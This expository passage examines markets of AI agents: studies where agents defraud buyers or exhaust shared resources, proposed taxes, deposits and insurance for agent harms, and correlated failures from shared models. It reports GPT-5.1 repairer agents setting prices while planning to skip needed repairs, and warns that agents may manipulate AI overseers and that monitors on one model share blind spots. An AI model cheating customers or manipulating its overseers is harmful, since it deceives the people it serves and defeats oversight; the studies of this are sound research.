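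Karten and colleagues then told buyers to compare each price with the normal range for the claimed quality, and to consider the seller's rating and their own past purchases. In markets with six fraudulent sellers, these "sceptical guardians" cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30 per cent, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Training a small Qwen model for the same job raised its fraud detection rate from 88 to 92 per cent. However, during training it bought only 17 to 33 per cent of the honestly described cars it considered, so its suspicion still reduced honest sellers' sales.

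The Lemon Market tests fraud better than carelessness, because its sellers didn't decide how much to spend on quality. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) gave sellers that choice. GPT-5.1 played four repairers and four customers. Each customer had an equal chance of a big or a small problem, and only the repairers knew which. A full repair cost the repairer $6 and fixed either problem, while a basic repair cost $2 and fixed only a small one. A working fix was worth $10 to the customer, who could instead stay away and keep $1.60.

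In a single round with no rules, repairers without special instructions charged about $8 for a full repair but planned to do the basic repair every time. A customer who accepted would have paid $8 for a 50% chance of a fix worth $10, losing $3 on average. No customer accepted, so the market collapsed. When repairers were liable for fixing the problem, every customer took part. Repairers still overcharged for small problems, but a customer who paid $8 got a fix worth $10.

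Letting customers see which repair they had received was less reliable, because they often misjudged the repairers' incentives. Repairers told to maximise their own income charged about $5 for a basic repair and $9 for a full one. They made $3 on either, so they had no reason to choose the wrong repair. Customers would have gained $3 on average from an honest repairer, but none of them bought. Repairers without special instructions charged about $4 and $7, which made the basic repair more profitable. Every customer bought from them, despite an expected gain of only $1. A careful agent can't profit from offering trustworthy terms if the customers' agents look only at the price.

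In markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers returned, but repairers kept planning to cheat unless instructed to care about customers. Letting customers recognise repairers, so that reputation mattered, raised customers' total income from $103 to $184 when repairers had no stated goal, but cut it from $160 to $55 when repairers were instructed to maximise their own income. Customers would have earned $102 by staying away.

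Instructions to care about customers ended most of the cheating. Repairers told to maximise the combined income of both sides attracted every customer, but they charged so little that they lost an average of $60 over the 16 rounds, which no owner could sustain for long. Repairers told to aim for fairness rarely left a problem unfixed and avoided ruinous losses, so an honest agent can stay in business if it also covers its costs. All the agents in these markets used the same model, and other models may behave differently.

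### Sharing a renewable resource

Agents can also harm one another without deceiving anyone. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. The agents can take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake, or 10 each, indefinitely. If they take 80 tonnes, the remaining 20 grow back to only 40. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes.

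A group survived if its resource lasted 12 months. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the best model's groups survived in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups did better when their members could talk, and when a prompt asked each agent to consider what would happen if everyone took the same amount. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the survival rates are weak evidence about current ones.

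Later researchers asked more exactly when such groups fail. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of one model run four households that share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and generates 7.25 by day, so together they need 11 more. The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts half full. With a stock of *S*, it regrows each day by

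*rS*(1 − *S*/60)

The reserve grows fastest at half capacity, *S* = 30. If *r* is 0.611, it regrows by 9.2 kWh at that level but by only 6.9 kWh at *S* = 15. Taking too much therefore reduces what the households can take later. They can avoid this by using less or by giving the reserve some of their daytime energy. In this example, they need to save only 1.8 kWh a night between them, or less than half a kWh each, to keep the reserve at 30, ignoring storage losses and wear.

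The agents had instructions to keep their own household supplied for as long as possible. They knew that heavy use could reduce the group's future supply, but they couldn't talk or see what the others had taken. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each setting ten times, for 24 rounds, with GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet the households' needs, and drained it when it couldn't. In the harsher of two shortages, the average reserve fell below 30 kWh between rounds five and seven.

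The study measures how far the reserve fell below half its current capacity, averaged over all rounds, but doesn't report survival rates. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the models with two calculated benchmarks: a planner who chooses a single policy for all four households, and a group of selfish optimisers, each of which considers only its own household.

| Who controls the households | Shortfall when need is 10% above peak regrowth | Shortfall when need is 20% above |
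|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 36% | 58% |
| Planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish optimisers, discount factor 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish optimisers, discount factor 0.90 | 36% | 58% |

The planner's result proves that the households could have preserved the reserve. Even selfish optimisers would have preserved it if they had been patient enough, for much the same reason that a patient owner lets timber grow under the harvest-or-wait rule. Grok's results almost exactly match those of selfish optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90.

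That match doesn't prove that Grok is impatient. The agents had no record of earlier rounds, and in the main tests the models used little step-by-step reasoning. They may have been trying to preserve the reserve but failed to work out how much they could safely take. If so, telling them the safe limit might be enough to stop them from taking too much.

### What changes in large groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents. Calling a language model for every decision would have been expensive, so each model wrote a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each of three games. An owner could read such a program before using it, which is harder with an agent that makes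 each decision afresh.

In one game, agents share a resource that starts full, at four units per agent. In each of 20 rounds, a restrained agent takes half of an equal share and a greedy agent takes a full share. The resource grows back completely if every agent is restrained, but if every agent is greedy, they use it all up and it never recovers.

The rules of this game make greed more tempting in a large group. When the resource is full, a greedy agent takes four units instead of two. In a group of four, one greedy agent lowers each restrained agent's next harvest from 2 units to 1.69. In a group of 256, that harvest falls only to 1.996. The greedy agent gains the same amount in either case, but its own share of the damage is much smaller in the large group.

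Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each starting with a model and a selfish or collective instruction. Users could copy one another and were more likely to copy someone who had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low. The agents could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so they couldn't punish individual cheats. The simulation shows which strategies spread when users look only at earnings, but not how quickly they would spread among real users.

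Selfish strategies can spread through copying even if no developer sets out to build a selfish agent. An owner who sees a neighbour's agent earning more can simply copy its instructions. El and Zou's training has a similar effect, since it also copies whatever won the last contest.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

People can avoid these failures. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones.

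Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for sharing a resource had several features in common. It was clear who could use the resource. The users helped to make the rules and adapted them to local conditions. They, or people who answered to them, watched for violations, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Users also had cheap ways to settle disputes, and the government let them organise themselves.

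Neither the households in the energy study nor the agents in the large groups could talk to each other, agree on rules or identify who had taken too much. Their failures therefore show how language models behave without such institutions, and some groups may do better with them.

GovSim-SelfGovern tests part of this idea by letting agents write their own rules for a shared resource. This raised the survival rate by 22.5 percentage points when the resource was abundant, but the advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity.

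A likely reason is that when a resource can't meet everyone's needs, any rule that protects it must leave someone short, and that agent has a strong reason to break the rule. If a lake can supply 50 tonnes of fish a month and five agents need 5 tonnes each, a limit of 10 tonnes per agent protects the lake and leaves everyone with plenty. If the lake can supply only 20 tonnes, the agents still need 25 between them, so protecting the fish means at least one agent gets too little. Ostrom's communities also faced bad years, but they could detect and punish violations, and their members expected to live beside one another for decades.

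Agents may find it harder than villagers to establish who belongs to the group. The villagers of Törbel could count their households and cows, but an owner can copy an agent at will. A limit on the use of a shared database therefore has to apply to owners, and the database's operator has to know who owns each agent.

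## Charging agents for the harm they cause

An operator that knows who owns each agent can also charge the owner for the harm the agent causes. A Pigouvian tax, like the toll on the congested service, sets the charge equal to the harm. The owner then has a reason to stop if the harm exceeds the benefit, and can pay and carry on if it doesn't.

### Who measures, who pays and when

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) divides the design of such a tax into several choices. The tax base is what the tax falls on, such as messages, stored records or kilowatt-hours. The taxpayer owes the money, and the remitter passes it on to the authorities, as a shop does with sales tax. The rate is the charge per unit.

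In an agent market, the marketplace could act as remitter, because its software handles every request and can refuse any that arrive without payment. Suppose an agent wants to send 1,000 messages to strangers, and each message wastes 2 cents' worth of the recipient's time. The marketplace adds $20 to the bill and delivers the messages once the agent has paid. The agent only needs to compare the $20 with what the messages are likely to earn, so the charge works even if the agent doesn't care about the recipients.

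Choosing the rate is harder. If the harm falls on the marketplace's customers, the operator has some reason to get the rate right, since they may leave. If it falls on outsiders, such as the owners of websites that agents crawl, the operator loses nothing by charging too little. An operator without competitors may also charge too much, because it keeps the revenue. A public body could set the rate instead, but it would know less about the market than the operator.

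The right rate can also change with the volume of activity. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, derive a tax on AI-generated content that makes good work harder to find. If *D* is the volume of such content, they assume that it does harm of *β* ln(1 + *ηD*), where *β* is how much the clutter bothers people and *η* sets the scale. The tax is the harm done by one more unit:

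*τ* = *βη*/(1 + *ηD*)

Zhang and Zhang conclude that a flat licence fee would be inefficient. But their tax falls as the clutter grows, because they assume that the first few articles do the most damage. If *β* is 2 and *η* is 1, the tax is 1 when the volume is 1 and 0.2 when the volume is 9. On a computer service close to capacity, each extra request does more harm than the last, so the tax should rise. An operator therefore has to learn how harm grows with volume before setting prices. Zhang and Zhang assumed their formula and did not estimate it from a real platform.

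### A fee for cluttering a shared database

Tomašev and colleagues give a more specific example in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Agents often look up information in a vector database, which finds text by its meaning. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies and unchecked summaries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The paper proposes that software compare each new entry with the verified ones already there and calculate a fee before accepting it. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and low for a new, verifiable one.

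Suppose a pure duplicate costs other agents 40 cents in extra searching over its lifetime, and the fee for submitting an entry is 40 cents multiplied by the share of the entry that is redundant. An entry that is 95 per cent redundant then costs 38 cents to submit, and one that is 10 per cent redundant costs 4 cents. If the database credits contributors 5 cents an entry, they lose 33 cents on the first and gain 1 cent on the second.

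Tomašev and colleagues warn that redundancy is sometimes harmless or even useful. Suppose only 30 per cent of submitted software fixes work, and a quick test passes every good fix but also one bad fix in five. A fix that passes one test has a 68 per cent chance of working. If a second agent independently gets the same result, the chance rises to 91 per cent. The second report may be almost identical to the first, so the fee would discourage a valuable check. Tomašev and colleagues say that wider use of the fee would require ways to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

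Similarity is also a poor guide to whether an entry is true, because an invented fix may resemble nothing in the database and so look highly original. The operator could charge the full fee at first and refund most of it if the entry passes a test, but the operator would then have to pay for the testing, which may cost more than the clutter does.

### A small tax on every interaction

Some harm comes more from the number of requests than from their content. When each action costs almost nothing, agents may haggle endlessly, query a service every second or probe other agents for weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modeled on the Tobin tax, which James Tobin proposed in the 1970s to discourage rapid currency speculation.

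Under a tax of a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that exchanges 20 messages to buy a $50 item pays 2 cents, while one that sends a million probing messages pays $1,000. The tax hardly affects ordinary purchases but makes brute-force tactics expensive. It is also easy to collect, because the operator only has to count messages.

However, the tax applies equally to useful and harmful messages. Even a one-cent tax would take about 4 per cent of the average x402 payment of 26 cents. Agents would also pay it repeatedly on work that passes through several of them, as in the resale chain for the checked report. A single firm that did all the steps internally would avoid the tax, even if it did them less well. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the tax has risks and downsides but do not estimate them.

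### Prices or permits

A regulator can limit an activity instead of taxing it, by issuing permits that owners may trade. If the regulator knew exactly how much every owner valued the activity, a tax and a limit could produce the same result. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares them when the regulator doesn't know this.

Suppose agents query a shared service, and the regulator must choose a rule before it knows the day's demand. The first thousand queries are worth $8 on a quiet day and $12 on a busy one, and each further thousand is worth $1 less than the one before. Quiet and busy days are equally likely.

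If every thousand queries does $4 of harm, a tax of $4 per thousand makes agents stop when another thousand would be worth less than the harm. Suppose that happens at 4,000 queries on a quiet day and 8,000 on a busy one. Permits for 6,000 queries a day would allow too many on quiet days and too few on busy ones, losing $2 of welfare each day.

Now suppose the service can handle 6,000 queries but crashes above that, causing large losses. The $4 tax leads to a crash on every busy day. A $6 tax prevents this, but it cuts use to 2,000 queries on quiet days, when the service has plenty of room, wasting $16 of value. Permits for 6,000 queries give the best result on both kinds of day. Taxes generally suit harm that grows steadily, while permits suit harm that rises sharply past a threshold. An operator that can measure demand and change its price every minute faces less of this uncertainty, so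 it may need only a price.

Two recent proposals for AI's energy use illustrate the choice. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes an earlier plan by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax on the agents' negotiation that used 0.3 kilowatt-hours and did 2.4 cents of climate damage would be about 1.6 cents. Bornstein and Bedi object that a data centre running on clean power would pay the same, and that companies could move to avoid the tax.

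One proposal is to create tradable allowances for the energy that companies use to run AI models for customers, excluding the energy used in training. Each company would receive free allowances based on how much computing it does and a benchmark for energy per unit of computing. Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing, and the benchmark is one unit of energy per unit of computing. Both receive 100 allowances. If one company uses only 80, it can sell the other 20 to the second company, which needs 120. Companies could save unused allowances for later years, and those that exceeded their limit would pay heavy penalties.

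Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses less computing under such a scheme. They assume that computing improves a model at a diminishing rate, set by *k*, and costs *a* per unit. The company then does best by using (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) units. If an allowance for one unit sells for *b*, the cost per unit rises to *a* + *b*, because even a company with spare allowances could have sold the ones it uses. With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

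The proof treats each company's allowance as fixed, but the proposal ties the allowance to how much computing the company does. A company that doubled its computing while exactly meeting the benchmark would eventually receive twice as many allowances, so it could grow without buying any. The scheme would still reward efficiency, but total energy use could rise unless the benchmark fell faster than demand grew.

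### Deposits that agents can lose

Taxes work best for small, frequent and predictable harms. Rare disasters are harder to price in advance, so a market can require a security deposit instead. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent place a deposit in escrow before it accepts a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the victim or to an insurance pool.

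The deposit must be large enough to make up for harm that the overseer misses. Suppose a shortcut saves an agent $500, and the overseer catches one shortcut in ten. A deposit of $5,000 makes the expected loss equal to the gain. But if the overseer wrongly blames one careful agent in a hundred, careful agents lose an average of $50 a job. Those that would have earned $40 a job will leave the market. A more accurate overseer allows a smaller deposit and makes fewer false accusations, so accuracy matters more than the size of the penalty.

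Deposits already work where anyone can check what happened. Bornstein and Bedi note that people in Michigan returned 95 per cent of bottles within a year of the state introducing a refundable deposit. Ethereum, a large blockchain, takes part of an operator's deposit if its software signs two conflicting blocks, because the two signatures prove the violation. Negligence leaves no such proof, so an AI overseer would have to judge it, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may try to manipulate that overseer. They propose that independent bodies supply these AI judges and test them strictly.

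### Liability and insurance

Courts can also make an owner pay after the harm has happened. In one early case, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund policy that its chatbot invented. With this approach, nobody has to predict the damage, but the victim must notice it, prove who caused it and find it worth suing over, and few people would go to court over a 2-cent message.

Insurance can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly cost. Suppose an agent that makes payments for a business has a 2 per cent chance each year of an error that costs outsiders $1 million. Having a person approve large transfers would cost the operator $12,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The average harm would fall from $20,000 a year to $5,000, so the safeguard would save society more than it costs. Whether the operator buys it depends on who bears the loss.

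| Operator's position | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not liable | $0 | $12,000 |
| Liable, but with only $100,000 to lose | $2,000 | $12,500 |
| Insured at a flat premium of $15,000 | $15,000 | $27,000 |
| Insured at a premium that matches its risk | $20,000 | $17,000 |

The safeguard saves the operator money only under the risk-based premium. These figures exclude the insurer's expenses. Insurance may have to be compulsory because, as the second row shows, an operator with few assets would rather go bankrupt after an accident than pay $17,000 a year for the safeguard and insurance. A marketplace could refuse entry to uninsured agents, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest varying the premium with an agent's role and tasks.

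*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives evidence from commercial property that premiums can change behaviour. When insurers charged more in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners installed new roofs and made other improvements. Others accepted higher deductibles, agreeing to pay more of any loss themselves, which lowers the premium without making the building safer. Tomei and colleagues see insurance as one of four ways in which markets can govern AI, along with independent audits, the standards that buyers set for their suppliers, and the checks that investors make before investing.

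To set risk-based premiums, insurers need to know which agents are risky. They usually learn this from past claims, but agents change too quickly for old claims to be a good guide. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest also using performance tests, including deliberate attempts to make an agent fail. They also want insurers to share accident records. Anaesthetists' insurers did this in the Closed Claims Project, which used malpractice claims to develop safer practices and so helped to reduce deaths and premiums. Trout works for a specialist AI insurance company, and several of his co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they have a commercial interest in the market they recommend.

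### When every client claims at once

Insurance works by spreading losses among many clients. Suppose 1,000 operators adopt the safeguard, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of a $1 million loss each year. The insurer expects five claims a year, totalling $5 million. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than 13 claims in a year is below 0.1 per cent, so $13 million will almost always cover them.

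Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and the 0.5 per cent is the chance that a flaw in the model makes them all fail together. Losses still average $5 million a year, but they come as a single $1 billion loss about once in 200 years. Premiums equal to the average loss bring in only $5 million, so investors must put up the other $995 million. If they want 8 per cent a year for taking that risk, each client's premium rises from $5,000 to about $85,000. With independent accidents, the same calculation adds only $640 to each premium. An operator's safeguards may also do little against a flaw in a model the operator doesn't control.

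Such losses are a serious possibility because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's provider. This protects insurers but leaves the operators who relied on the model to pay for the damage, and many won't be able to.

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. They expect catastrophes costing more than the low tens of billions of dollars to be too large for private markets. For these, they suggest government support, a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Tomei and colleagues point out that such a bond may pay out too little or too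 much if its trigger doesn't match the actual losses.

### Objections to charging for harm

All these schemes need some measure of harm. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that misinformation and discrimination are hard to trace to particular outputs or systems. They reply that a tax can be based on something easier to measure, such as electricity use or the number of tokens a model produces, and can vary by place. This works for pollution from power stations, where the harm rises with electricity use, but it works badly for deception, because a false message uses no more electricity than an honest one. Faivre and Cen accept that taxes may not suit some harms, particularly violations of rights such as privacy.

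It may also be unclear whom to charge. If five agents contribute to an accident, each owner can blame the other four. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the law, which already holds a company responsible for what its employees do together, could treat a group of agents the same way. They would also require every agent, including those that other agents create, to have an identity tied to a legal owner. That would be practical in a marketplace that checks identities before admitting agents, but not on an open network where anyone can trade through a new blockchain address.

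Even a well-aimed charge may fail to change what agents do, as in *MemeEconomy*, where models kept choosing harmful memes that lost them karma. But the owner pays the charge and can change the agent's instructions or replace the model. Faivre and Cen argue that if the owner raises prices instead, customers will buy less of the harmful service. The owner may also pay and carry on, which is the right result if the charge covers the full harm and the activity is worth more than that harm, but not if the charge is too low.

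Agents may avoid a fee by staying just below the level at which it begins, such as by sending 999 messages an hour when the fee starts at 1,000. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that overseers keep some of their warning thresholds secret. Secrecy could help overseers catch misconduct, but it doesn't suit a tax, because agents can't respond to a price they don't know.

Operators can avoid a charge by moving. After Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, more than half of the trading in Swedish shares moved to London. An AI company could move its computing abroad even more easily. Bornstein and Bedi propose giving allowances away to reduce the incentive to move. Governments can also tax AI services in the customer's country, as many already do with other digital services. A customer could still avoid this tax by building its own model, though Faivre and Cen expect this to be too expensive for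 most companies. A fee for using a particular database or website is harder to escape, because an agent has to pay it wherever its owner is based.

A deposit can't cover catastrophic damage. An agent with $5,000 in escrow could cause $50 million of damage, and its owner might be unable to pay the rest. Almost no one could afford a deposit large enough to cover that. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat charges and deposits as one layer of protection alongside testing, monitoring and the power to shut agents down. Tomei and colleagues likewise don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

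### What exists so far

Only a few of these schemes operate today, and most of those that do were not designed for agents.

| Scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| Fees for crawling websites | Cloudflare offers them |
| Liability for what an AI system does | Courts apply existing law, as in the Air Canada case |
| Insurance for AI agents | Mostly accidental cover under older policies; some early policies cover AI explicitly |
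| Tax on data centres' electricity use | Approved by lawmakers in Virginia |
| Database fee, interaction tax, deposits judged by an AI overseer | Proposals by Tomašev and colleagues |
| Tax on the volume of AI-generated content | A formula from Zhang and Zhang's theoretical model |
| Tradable allowances for AI computing | Bornstein and Bedi's proposal, with a mathematical model |

Insurance is the most widespread way of charging agents for the harm they cause, but it does little yet to make them safer. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither mentioned the risk nor charged for it. Careful and careless operators may therefore pay the same premium. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate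 survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, which leaves operators without cover.

Virginia's tax gives data centres a reason to save electricity, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that sends spam from one that books a train. The database fee would be more precise, and an operator could test it without a new law. The operator could charge half its users and compare how many useful and useless entries each half submitted.

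## How dependence on shared infrastructure builds up unseen

A database operator can charge for a useless entry because it can inspect the entry before accepting it. Dependence on shared infrastructure is harder to charge for. An agent that starts using the most popular model or cloud slightly increases the number of agents that would fail together, but nothing goes wrong at the time, and its owner may not know that the shared component exists.

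### One purchase, layer by layer

Each morning, a bakery's agent pays a forecaster 26 cents for a prediction of the day's demand. Both businesses rely on many other firms that aren't visible in the purchase.

The bakery rents its agent from a software company, which pays a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for the underlying language model. The forecaster's agent may use the same model. The developer runs the model in a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that share network links and control systems. The forecaster may also host its website in that region.

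Before the sale, an identity service may confirm that the agent acts for the bakery. A facilitator then checks the payment, and a blockchain records the transfer of a digital dollar that another company issues. The two agents also need a communication protocol, a common set of rules for requests and replies. A protocol can't lose power as a data centre can, but a flaw in its design affects everyone who follows it.

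All this depends on open-source packages, software that anyone may use and change for free. TechTarget's *Vibe coding is killing open source, increasing software risk* cites a 2026 report by the security company Black Duck, which found that the average application contains more than 1,100 open-source components. The bakery's software and the forecaster's probably share some of these components, such as a package that encrypts messages.

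### Why the lower layers stay hidden

In Hayek's example, users of tin could economise without knowing why its price had risen. Similarly, the bakery can decide whether a forecast is worth 26 cents without knowing how the forecaster made it. This saves the bakery effort, but it can't tell from the price which cloud the forecaster uses or who else uses that cloud.

It would be expensive for a bakery to trace everything its suppliers depend on. If every firm has ten suppliers, the bakery has up to 100 at the second level and 1,000 at the third, and no contract with any of them. Its direct suppliers may keep their own suppliers secret or replace them without notice. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that people who use agents may not know whether or how they depend on third-party products, providers and data.

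A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in an application, can reveal some of what the application depends on. But according to Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026), the vast majority of open-source applications don't come with one, despite US and EU mandates. Such a list also doesn't show whether anyone still maintains each component.

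A firm could list all its suppliers and still not know how many other firms use the same ones. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that when an industry builds its services on a few models, it creates a shared dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or remove with its own controls.

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), a study of a computer system for worm biologists, Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder observed that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks. Researchers using a server think about their research until the server goes down. Similarly, the bakery may first learn that it depends on the cloud region on the morning when no forecast arrives.

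AI can also fail without anyone noticing. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time while its answers get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed it or because it now serves a different kind of customer. A monitor that checks only whether the service responds will miss this. If a thousand agents use that model, they can all get worse together without an outage. To notice the decline, the agents' owners have to compare the answers with what later happens.

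Long periods without failures can also increase dependence. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models people who let AI do their reasoning and gradually lose the ability to check it. They estimate the risk of an AI failure from how often they have seen one. If they start from a monthly risk of 2 per cent and give each new month a weight of 10 per cent, a year without failures lowers their estimate to about 0.6 per cent. They then rely on AI more, which raises the true risk in the model. Meng acknowledges that people who understood this process wouldn't necessarily lower their estimate. A year without failures can also be evidence of reliability, and the model assumes but does not test that growing reliance makes failures more likely.

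### When the backup shares the fault

Suppose the bakery signs up a second forecaster in case the first one fails. Each is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the time, or 0.01 per cent, which is less than an hour a year.

Now suppose half of each forecaster's downtime comes from one cloud region that both use. The region is down 0.5 per cent of the time, and both forecasters fail whenever it does. They are therefore down together for about 44 hours a year, some fifty times as long as the bakery expected. The second forecaster prevents only half of the bakery's lost hours, though it costs the same as an independent one.

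Each forecaster's own record shows 1 per cent downtime, which doesn't reveal the overlap. To find it, the bakery would have to compare when the two went down. That works if the region fails for an hour every week or two, but not if it fails for days once in ten years.

### Why adding agents doesn't help

A market with many agents might seem safe because a few failures leave plenty of others working. How safe it is depends on how closely the failures are linked. Let each of *N* agents fail with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the failures of any two, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of agents that fail has a variance of

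*p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the market grows, because separate accidents average out. The first term doesn't depend on *N*.

With 1,000 agents and *p* = 1 per cent, the share of agents that are down has a standard deviation of about 0.3 per cent if failures are independent. In almost every hour, between 0 and 2 per cent of the agents are down. If *ρ* is 0.5, the standard deviation is 7 per cent, and it would not be noticeably lower with a million agents.

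The forecasters' shared cloud gives a correlation of almost exactly 0.5 between their outages. If 1,000 agents depend on one such region, about five are down in a normal hour, but all 1,000 are down for 44 hours a year. The average number down at any time is still ten. Spreading the agents evenly over four regions that fail independently would halve the standard deviation of the share that is down, to 3.5 per cent, while adding more agents to a single region would barely reduce it.

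Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for the worst cases. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as preliminary. In their example, a flaw in a shared model occurs in 3 per cent of periods and causes each agent a loss of 1 unit, while unrelated accidents cause each agent an average loss of 0.15, so the overall average is 0.18. In a large group, the worst 5 per cent of periods include every period with the flaw, so the average loss in them is 0.6 from the flaw plus 0.15 from accidents, or 0.75. Without the shared flaw, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent would approach 0.15 as the group grew. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the real ones.

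The same mathematics applies to AI systems that monitor agents. Nagaraj and Lee show that if all the monitors use the same model, they share its blind spots, and adding more monitors can't remove those blind spots.

### The cost of thinking alike

Sharing a model can reduce welfare even when the model works as intended. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can all end up making worse choices even though each one gains by adopting a more accurate algorithm.

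For example, two buyers each need to hire one of three sellers, only one of whom is good. They choose in random order, and the second can't hire the seller the first has taken. A shared ranking model puts the good seller first 65 per cent of the time. A buyer's own test does so 55 per cent of the time, and the two buyers' tests err independently. When either method doesn't put the good seller first, it is equally likely to put them second or last.

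| How the buyers choose | Each buyer's chance of hiring the good seller |
|---|---|
| Both use the shared model | 41.3% |
| Both use their own tests | 42.4% |
| One uses the model, the other its own test | 49.1% with the model, 39.1% with the test |

Each buyer does better using the model, whatever the other does, so both use it. As a result, both do slightly worse than if neither had. When the model is wrong, the second buyer repeats the mistake, which a separate test might have caught. But if the model were right more than about 70 per cent of the time, both would be better off sharing it.

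### How one failure causes others

Agents can also fail one after another. If the bakery's forecaster stops, the bakery orders no flour, and its supplier's agent may cancel a delivery. The branching ratio is the average number of further agents that each failing agent brings down directly. With a ratio of 0.5, one failure leads on average to 0.5 more, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of two including the first. With a ratio of 0.9, the average total is ten. If the ratio exceeds 1, each round of failures can be larger than the last.

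Nagaraj and Lee model a large group in which links between agents form at random. If each agent has an average of ten links and a failure crosses each link 20 per cent of the time, the branching ratio is 2. A large cascade then reaches a share *S* of the agents, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−2*S*)

A large cascade reaches about 80 per cent of agents. A single failure at a random agent has about an 80 per cent chance of growing that large, because some cascades die out early by chance. Cutting the chance that a failure crosses a link from 20 to 8 per cent would lower the average number of further failures each failure causes to 0.8, which would prevent large cascades altogether. Real networks often have a few agents with very many links, which can let failures spread at a lower average.

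A market operator could also divide the agents into separate groups. With a ratio of 2 and four equal groups, one initial failure can reach at most about 20 per cent of the market. This protection weakens if failures start in several groups at once, as they would if a cloud that all four relied on went down. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that an attacker can cause failures in every group if the groups share passwords or suppliers.

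Cutting technical links may not be enough to prevent large cascades, because agents can also persuade one another. Suppose each compromised agent passes a fault to an average of 0.8 others through technical links. This branching ratio looks safe because it is below 1, but each compromised agent also persuades an average of 0.4 others to take harmful actions. If the persuaded agents can spread the fault in both ways, the total ratio is 1.2, and a large cascade reaches about 31 per cent of the agents. If agents that were only persuaded can't pass on the technical fault, the group stays below the threshold of 1.

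Nagaraj and Lee find that even agents running on different models can fail together if they copy one another more under stress. It is still an open question whether agents do this. Nagaraj and Lee suggest testing it by giving agents less time or conflicting information.

### Why owners buy too little backup

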